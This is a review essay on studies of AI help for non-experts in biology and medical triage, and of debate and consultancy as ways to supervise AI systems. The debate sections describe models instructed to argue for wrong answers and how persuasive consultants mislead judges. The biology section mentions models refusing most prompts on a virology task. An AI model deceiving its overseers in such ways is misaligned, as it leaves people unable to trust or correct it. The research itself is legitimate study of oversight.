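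The differences from experts are also small given the number of questions. A score of 27.7% on 60 questions has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of questions alone, and a score of 41.3% on 40 questions has one of about 8 points. The assisted participants' leads of 5.5 and 10.3 points on the virology and pathogen tests are about as large as one standard error, and so is their 7-point shortfall on the molecular biology test. The uncertainty in these differences would be somewhat smaller if experts and non-experts answered the same questions. The safest reading is that assisted non-experts did about as well as experts working quickly without models.

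### Comparison with the models alone

Non-experts would have scored 49.2% on the molecular biology questions if they had copied a model's answers. That is nearly twice what they scored with a model's help and about 17 points more than the experts, who outscored assisted non-experts only on this test. On LAB-Bench, copying would have scored 18 points higher than assisted non-experts did.

These results also mean that the biology tests were not sandwiching experiments, because the average model beat the experts on the pathogen test and models beat them on the molecular biology test too. Non-experts could match the experts while still scoring below the model, so the tests could not show whether non-experts can exceed a model's own limits with its help.

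When people can choose among several models, the comparison with "the model alone" depends on which model's score is used. Zhang and colleagues give the average over models for some sets and the best model's score for others, and the 49.2% and 60.5% appear to be scores of the best. The best score is a high bar because participants couldn't know beforehand which model would do best on a given set. The average is closer to what someone would get by picking one model and trusting it. On the pathogen test, assisted people scored almost the same as the average (41.3% against 41.1%).

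The researchers did little to improve the models' performance on the question sets, giving each model the question in a single prompt with no solved examples. Models prompted this way still outscored assisted people on most sets, which reverses Bowman's 2022 result. Longer reasoning by the newer models probably explains some of the change.

The participants' notes partly explain the results. Another language model, which wasn't told who had assistance, sorted the notes into categories. According to Zhang and colleagues, 81% of assisted participants asked a model directly for the answer, but 83% also tried to verify a model's output, and 52% were unsure which model to believe when models disagreed. One participant reported that Claude accepted an option on a virology question that Gemini gave reasons to reject, and then researched the point independently.

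These participants often couldn't tell a good source from a bad one, so checking like this made less sense for them. One unaided participant complained that the available sources were far too complex to understand, and someone who can't follow the literature can't use it to correct a model. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models scored higher, and they suggest that under-reliance explains part of the shortfall.

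The all-or-nothing format made it riskier for participants to change the model's answers. Changing one mark in a fully correct answer made the whole answer wrong, and correcting only one of two mistakes gained nothing. A participant would therefore need to be more reliable than the model on individual statements, and often on several at once, for overruling it to be worthwhile.

### The exception on Humanity's Last Exam

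On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted people scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. It was the study's only set of knowledge questions on which they clearly beat the average model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that back-and-forth conversation is especially useful on open-ended tasks.

One reason to doubt this is that a few participants found questions from this set in full on the web. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early and gathered more answers on other sets, but that doesn't remove any answers participants had already looked up. Participants had also found a few LAB-Bench questions online. In that case, the researchers kept collecting data and asked participants not to look at the answers. They were confident that participants complied, partly because hourly pay gave them no reason to cheat.

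The set also had only 18 questions, with one participant on each. Five right answers would give 27.8%, and four would give 22.2%, the same as the best model.

It isn't clear that the questions were open-ended, either. Zhang and colleagues call them short-answer in some places and single-choice in another, and one participant discussed the answer options in their notes. A simpler explanation is that people had up to four hours, several models to compare and tools that could search the web, while each model alone had one prompt. That would still be an advantage of working with a person, but a program could provide most of it.

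### The task where models didn't help

On Long-Form Virology, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The task took up to 13 hours, with two hours of study and then six parts in sequence. Assisted people did significantly better on one part and worse on three.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that they gave every participant the published paper on which the task is based. Finding that paper and recognising it as the right one would normally be a large part of the work, and a model could have helped with it. Instead, participants only had to read the paper and apply it. One unaided participant supported this explanation, writing that the task was manageable without a model because there was little information to find or summarise.

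If that explanation is right, much of the gain on the other sets may have come from finding and condensing information. Participants' opinions partly support this. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But in the notes, corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common with models than without. The confidence interval, 6 to 67 points, is too wide to show which kind of help mattered most.

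The scores of models working alone on this task are a poor basis for comparison. Two of the four models refused most of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. On one part, they also graded people on seven criteria and models on ten, because they had left a required instruction out of the human version.

### Confidence and time

Assisted people were more confident than unaided people at every half-hour check, and somewhat better at knowing when they were right. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for unaided people.

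Extra time helped mainly the participants who had a model. On most question sets, their scores rose from one check to the next, while the scores of participants without a model hardly changed. This fits the low score of skilled non-experts in GPQA, who also had web access and plenty of time.

Answering questions about a procedure is also different from carrying it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory tasks with or without models. The main outcome was achieved by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not significant. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes this study and Zhang's as complementary, because Zhang's tasks require knowledge and reasoning, at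 which models are already near expert level, while laboratory work also requires manual skill.

### Medical scenarios for the general public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a much larger experiment on a more familiar kind of problem. In autumn 2024, the Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and asked them to imagine having a set of symptoms at home. Each person worked through up to two of ten scenarios.

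Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, everyday life and medical history. It deliberately included unnecessary detail, so that participants had to work out what mattered, as real patients do. Participants then chose which health service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

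Three doctors wrote and revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined the four lists. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. Participants didn't know which one they had. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most turned to a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

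| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names a relevant condition during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Assisted participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone, chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Assisted participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

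People using chatbots were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined. Every chatbot group scored under 34.5%, so the control group must have scored below about 48%, which is still poor. Control participants were also more likely to name a "red flag" condition, meaning a serious one that a doctor would want to rule out.

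None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right service. Across all participants, 43% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious their symptoms were. Bean and colleagues also checked whether people overestimated severity, since a cautious chatbot might send everyone to hospital, but found no significant sign of it.

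In the study by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots did worse than the control group at naming conditions but equally well at deciding where to seek help. On their project page, Bean and colleagues overstate these results, writing that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off searching online or using their own judgment. The models alone, given the whole scenario, beat the control group on both questions, so the poor performance came from people and chatbots working together.

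### Where the information was lost

The middle rows of the table show that information was lost at two points. Given the complete scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with participants they did so in about 69% of cases. Participants then included one in their own answers less than 34.5% of the time.

Some accuracy was lost before the model replied. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited what the model could suggest. ChatBench's participants had made similar omissions, but these are more understandable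 in patients, because knowing which symptoms matter is itself a medical skill. Doctors ask questions to get the missing information, and Bean and colleagues argue that a chatbot for patients would need to do the same.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave the right answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused its answer on a single unimportant term in the participant's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

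Small changes in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A patient who asked only once could not tell how much the advice depended on the phrasing. Bowman's participants had learned to reset the chat and ask again for this reason, but they had a hundred questions to practise on.

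The larger loss in accuracy happened after the models had suggested a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants finally named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad.

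Given these figures, a relevant condition must have appeared in at least half of the conversations where the participant failed to name one. In ChatBench, the right answer appeared in only about a third of the failed conversations with GPT-4o. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but medical users evidently had more trouble choosing between suggestions. A layperson can sometimes follow the working in a mathematics answer but has little basis for choosing from a list of three possible illnesses.

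Some participants relied on how the model sounded. When asked to explain their choice, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful, including one who withheld some of the symptoms and later used them to test the conditions the model had suggested. Some participants steered the conversation away from a model's mistake and reached the right answer, so non-experts can catch errors in this setting, but the average scores show that they didn't do so often.

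### How far to trust the 95%

The 60-point gap in naming conditions between the models alone and assisted people may exaggerate how much people lost. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to include a right one. The doctors' list was also generous because it combined suggestions from four doctors.

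The question about services doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to choose one of five options. The models averaged 56.3% and people 43%, a gap of about 13 points. But the models were also wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so copying their answers would have been a poor way to decide whether to go to hospital.

To separate the effect of conversation from the effect of involving people, Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who consulted each of the three models and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far below the 94.9% that the models reached alone, and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. Passing the scenario through a conversation therefore lost a good deal of information even with a language model on both sides, though human participants lost much more.

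The simulated patients were also poor stand-ins for real ones. When choosing a service, they were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, whereas real people varied. Real people were no more likely to name conditions correctly in the scenarios where simulated patients did well. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well it helped real people and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

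Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how accurately people answered with the models' help. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of licensing exam questions. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

The experiment has other limits, several of which Bean and colleagues acknowledge. Participants weren't ill, so they lacked a real patient's urgency. They received £2.25 each, which gave them less reason to persist than Zhang's hourly workers had. The researchers chose common conditions that people may recognise without help, and a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones. They preregistered the human experiment but added the tests of models alone afterwards. They also replaced 98 participants whose chatbot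 had failed to reply because of technical faults.

Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks. They are unsure whether those gains would help real users or only widen the gap between the model's performance and that of the person using it.

### Why models helped in one study and not the other

The two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute their results to a single cause. Zhang's participants used stronger models than Bean's and had hours to work, while Bean's did a short online task. The ten participants who answered most of Zhang's questions also spent two months getting used to the models.

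The unaided scores differed even more. Zhang's participants scored about 5% without help, on questions they could hardly understand, so almost any competent help would raise their accuracy. The control group in Bean's study may have named a relevant condition nearly half the time, using common knowledge and well-written public health pages. A chatbot had to improve on that from a partial account of the symptoms.

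Zhang's participants also had each question in a document, worded by specialists and with every relevant detail. Most of them asked a model for the answer directly. A better model answers such requests better. It helps less when a message leaves out the decisive symptom, unless the model asks about it, and a person who is actually ill has no written scenario to paste.

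## Debates over a text the judge cannot read

People who consult one chatbot hear the case for one answer, and they often can't tell when that answer is wrong. In a debate, two debaters who know more than the judge argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Their proposal depends on lying convincingly being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth.

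Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four experiments with human judges on stories from QuALITY. In the two from 2022, reading arguments for both answers didn't make people more accurate. In the later two, judges of debates between skilled debaters were right more often than judges who heard only one side. The later two hid the story from the judge, which probably explains much of the difference.

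### How debate and consultancy work

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) cut QuALITY's four-option questions to two options, the right answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. They randomly assigned one answer to each debater. Both debaters had read the story and could reread it at any time. The judge saw only the question and the two answers.

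The judge began by giving each answer a probability. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns. The judge could ask questions or say what remained unclear. The judge also updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see.

Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words appeared in the story, but anything else a debater wrote might be false. The software also held back each debater's turn until both had finished, because the one defending the wrong answer often took longer.

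The judge decided when to stop and received the score

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who gave the right answer 90% scored −0.15, one who gave it 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 5% scored −4.3. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The penalty meant that a judge who was 90% sure should continue only if another round was likely to make them at least 92% sure. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by average score.

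Consultancy uses almost the same procedure with one debater removed. A single consultant argues for one of the two answers. That answer is correct half the time, and the judge isn't told when. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. A judge who doubts the consultant has to ask the consultant for the contrary evidence.

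This is harsher than an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, which usually tries to answer correctly. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training a model on human ratings. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the model may learn to give wrong answers that sound right.

### What hiding the story does

Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters knowledge the judge lacks, and nobody needs a degree. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge rarely helps. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Each person judged only one question per story, because what they learned in one debate might have affected their judgment in another.

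The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of that to the judge per round. In debates between people, judges saw about 3.5% of the story, so they had to rely on the debaters' choice of passages.

### The 2022 experiments

The two earlier experiments used a different kind of gap. Judges could open the whole story but had little time to read it.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, some right and some wrong. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

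The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the story, which was typically about 5,000 words long. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages selected for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well as the story and passages. Judges could click on a passage to go to its place in the story.

The passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. On the largest group of questions, about half the set, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the passages added, and 71.7% with both the passages and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them, which was sensible because one of every two arguments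 defended a wrong answer.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer responded to the other. In their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers hired 32 judges, kept the best 16 after a trial, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges answered after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals. The comparison group had the story and the selected passages, but no arguments or rebuttals.

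Judges without arguments chose correctly 74.8% of the time on their first judgment, compared with 72.8% for judges with arguments. After the rebuttals, the figures were 74.8% and 72.2%. None of these differences was significant. Judges could also abstain, and the payments at first made this worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure. When the researchers raised this threshold to 75%, judges with and without arguments were right about equally often on the questions they answered.

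Raters who had read four of the stories scored the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, so the quality of the writing doesn't seem to explain the failure. They noticed, though, that some questions concerned interpretation, such as a story's mood. Those questions had a good case for both answers, so a debate was unlikely to settle them.

### Human debaters in 2023

Michael and colleagues had people debate in place of future AI systems, which might argue much better than the models of the time. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team. The participants were not typical non-experts, and those on the research team knew what the experiment was testing. Everyone learned the right answer after each session, and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had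 gone wrong.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a person. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) and remained so after adjusting for which judges took part in which condition (p = 0.049). The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups of sessions also differed in when they took place and who took part. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies.

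The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had kept the decisive evidence from them. A judge who asks for such evidence and gets none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote it. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, by contrast, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round.

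Judges with human consultants also did badly under the rule used to score them, averaging −1.24, while judges of human debates averaged −0.89. A judge who answered 50–50 on every question and stopped at once would have scored −1. The penalty for continuing lowered the consultancy average by at most about 0.2, so even without it those judges would have scored no better than −1, although they were right 74% of the time. Some of them had given high probabilities to wrong answers, which the rule penalizes heavily.

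### Why AI consultants looked good

Michael and colleagues also ran both procedures with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken alone, these figures suggest that an opponent does not make judges more accurate.

GPT-4 was not good at arguing for wrong answers, however. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. GPT-4 often made weak arguments for a wrong answer or gave away evidence against it, so judges chose the other one. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges found no such giveaway but couldn't be sure that they hadn't missed one.

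The 80% therefore partly measures how easily judges could catch GPT-4 lying. A more persuasive consultant would probably have lowered it. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may also have made it worse at this task.

GPT-4 was also a weak debater. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters, and judges rated it much lower at responding to its opponent. Michael and colleagues concluded that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Accuracy changed in those directions, but by only 6 points in each case, and neither change was significant.

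### More persuasive models in 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better arguments from models. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each turn it wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit per round of 150 words for each debater and 300 for a consultant.

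A program checked each quotation by looking for the same words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow, and were told to trust only the verified ones. The program could confirm that a quotation was in the story, but not that it meant what the debater claimed.

The researchers recruited 30 people and trained them for a week on easier questions, showing them the right answers. After a second week without answers, they kept 21, chosen by how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. The researchers did not select for accuracy because nobody would have an answer key in real use. In the main test, the judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions and got no feedback.

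Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60%. That baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it could easily be 10 points off, but this is unlikely to explain the 28-point gain from debate. Khan and colleagues compare these results with an expert score of 89%, from readers who answered QuALITY's hard questions with the full story and no time limit. They expect such readers would score higher on the questions in their study, because they kept only those that every such reader had answered correctly.

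Judges were more often right when they were more confident. In debates where the judge could not ask questions, 65% of judgments were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. With debate, confidence-weighted votes among several judges were 95% to 98% accurate. Each judge had read a separately generated debate on the question, so the vote could compensate for weak arguments as well as careless judging.

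The table gives the share of correct judgments in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the judge could see | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story for 90 seconds, selected passages | 73.3% | – | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story for 5 minutes per judgment, selected passages | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what debaters quoted | – | 74% | 84% |
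| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Only what debaters quoted | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Only what debaters quoted | 60% | 78% | 88% |

(The one-turn row covers the largest group of questions. The two-turn row gives the second judgment under the first payment scheme and counts abstentions as not correct.)

### What persuasiveness did to accuracy

Khan and colleagues made their best debaters more persuasive without training them to persuade. They had the debaters write more arguments and chose among them, or had another model criticise a draft that the debater then revised. Using these methods with several models produced 20 debaters of varying strength. The researchers ran a tournament between them, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and rated them as chess players are rated, by which opponents they beat.

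When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. Persuasiveness helped both sides, but helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, however, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because those arguing for wrong answers improved more. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so choosing among drafts mainly improved their cases for wrong ones.

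*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves, and judges again became more accurate as debaters became stronger. But in single-turn versions, stronger consultants also made judges more accurate, so a more persuasive consultant doesn't always do harm.

The evidence from human judges is more limited. In Khan and colleagues' study, people judged less accurately when they read debates by two lower-rated debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than when they read debates by GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 was rated far lower. People and models may be persuaded by different things. GPT-4-Turbo may also have been better at finding the right passage, which would help judges even if it argued no more persuasively.

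### Why the results changed after 2022

Michael and colleagues attribute their better result partly to letting judges ask questions. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge and found identical accuracy, so questions probably explain little of the improvement, at least for debates between models. Letting the judge decide when to stop may have mattered more in 2023, since a debater who lied could never be sure of having the last word.

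Judge training may also have helped. Khan's judges practiced for a week and were shown the answers, and Michael's learned from their mistakes throughout. But Parrish's two-turn experiment also kept only the better half of its judges and told them after each question how much they had earned.

The larger change was that judges could no longer open the story. In 2022, judges with the story and a few selected passages were right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments, and the arguments had to improve on that. Judges who can't open the story are right 60% of the time or less without arguments, so almost anything true that a debater reveals will help.

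Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence, while the later studies mostly compared two opposing debaters with one consultant who is wrong half the time. Arguments may add nothing to good evidence even if debate works better than consultancy. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge that could not read the story, it was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had also found people no more accurate with passages and arguments than with passages alone. Neither of the later experiments gave human judges the quotations without the arguments, so it isn't clear how much the debating contributed.

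The number of quotations can't be the whole explanation, though. Michael's human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than a pair of debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. It seems to matter that someone on each side chooses the evidence.

### What a checked quotation can settle

These experiments depend on evidence that anyone can check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Verified quotations are also likely to help less on specialist questions, since a judge may not understand a line from a science textbook. In Khan's trials with model judges, debate did not help on exam questions with no hidden text.

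In 26% of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting the story, and in 14% the story only implied it. Many specialist questions are also hard to answer by quotation, because the answer follows from several facts and a method for combining them.

The judges also knew that one of the two answers was right, which the researchers ensured by choosing the answers themselves. If a model chose both answers to a question with no answer key, both could be wrong, and a judge who picked the better-defended one would still be mistaken.

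Debate also did not beat the model alone. GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer 92.5% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave it the story and asked it directly, compared with 88% for the people judging its debates, though the question sets may not have been identical. A person who could trust the model would have had no reason to hold a debate. Debate is meant for cases where the model might be arguing for a wrong answer, and these experiments created such cases by instructing it to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

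## Debates over facts the judge does not know

Someone judging a debate about nuclear fusion or vaccines often lacks the verified quotations that the QuALITY judges could rely on. If one debater cites a record-breaking experiment and the other denies that it happened, the judge must decide whom to believe.

At least two experiments have asked people to judge debates over facts they did not know. In both, people were more accurate after a debate than before it, but consultancy did not help them overall. After a debate they were right only 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 84% and 88% for people who judged skilled debaters arguing over a story hidden from the judges. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person.

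### Ten unfamiliar technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror molecules, exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then wrote ten pairs of more specific statements per topic. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

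Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, debated each pair. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The debater with the false statement had to keep its arguments consistent with the false general statement, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards the same position. In the debate on supersonic flight, one side pointed out that the Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

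Carro and colleagues recruited judges on Prolific whose first language was English and told them not to look anything up. Each judge picked the general statement they believed, then a specific statement, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read one debate and chose again. Another group had a consultancy session with Claude instead. The analysis included 507 people across five conditions.

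| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges with the true general belief | 47 people | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, judges with the false general belief | 45 people | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
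| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, more than it did among people who read debates.

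### What the 16-point gain amounts to

The judges were right on 53 of 92 questions after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. So the experiment shows that debate improved on the judges' first answers, but not that it made individual judges clearly better than chance.

The judges started below 50% because many of them were misinformed. Someone who believes that no supersonic airliner ever flew will pick the false statement about American policy, since it follows from that belief. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges in each condition to start with the true general belief, so they randomly removed some responses where the sample was uneven. This let them see whether debate led people to abandon true beliefs as well as false ones, but it also made the starting score depend partly on this balancing. Judges with the false belief gained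 24 points and those with the true belief gained 9, so a better-informed group would probably have gained less overall. Even after the debate, judges with the false belief were wrong more often than right.

The evidence that debate helps more than consultancy is weaker than the two p-values suggest. After the session, people who had read debates scored about 9 points higher than people who had questioned a consultant, but with groups this small the difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The groups differed more clearly in how much their scores changed, with the debate group gaining 16 points and the consultancy group losing 2.5. But the debate group had started 10 points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct. The consultancy group also had to type questions, and it earned about £11.50 an hour on average, compared with about £17 for the debate group.

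Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit appears to transfer to related questions. They tested this by giving 89 people a debate on one claim and then asking about a different claim within the same topic. For example, someone who had learned from a debate about the 1970s ban that supersonic airliners existed should do better on a question about an accident in 2000 that involved one. These judges scored 58.4%, almost the same as the 57.6% of people who answered the question they had read about, but the data are compatible with both full transfer and none. The confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, and the adjusted p-value against chance is 1.0. The two debate groups could also differ by about 14 points in either direction without the experiment detecting it.

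The firmest result comes from voting. Carro and colleagues afterwards formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate without talking to each other. Before the debate, the groups' votes were right less than half the time, because voting cannot correct a misconception that the members share. After it, votes weighted by confidence were right in 47 of 72 groups, a result that would rarely occur by chance. Unweighted votes were right in 45, so the weighting made very little difference. Among groups in which most members began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 19% to 44%, still below chance. When other participants discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose by 5 points.

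Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Of the judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 94% in the hidden-story debates that Khan and colleagues ran without questions from the judge.

No experts answered the questions, so it is unknown how much the debates narrowed the gap to expert accuracy. The research team wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's website, and no specialist checked them. Some are debatable. For example, the statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs is counted as true, but that depends on what one calls an organ.

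Carro and colleagues also don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 picks the right statement when asked directly, but five other commercial models, all chosen to be weaker than the debater, did so 85% to 93% of the time. A participant who had asked one of those models would have scored about 30 points higher than the people who read debates.

### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They took 121 claims from a dataset in which experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. From 650 people on Prolific, they selected 68, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

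Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true and could cite relevant reference sources. The judge could question either copy in each of three rounds. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
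| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final scores after debate with those after consultancy. Most of the 15.2-point difference comes from how badly consultancy went for mainstream judges. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

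In the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, people's prior general beliefs largely decided which specific statement they chose. By contrast, sceptics and believers in the mainstream account of COVID-19 started out almost equally accurate on specific claims, so a person's general outlook did little to predict whether they knew, for example, how well a cloth mask works.

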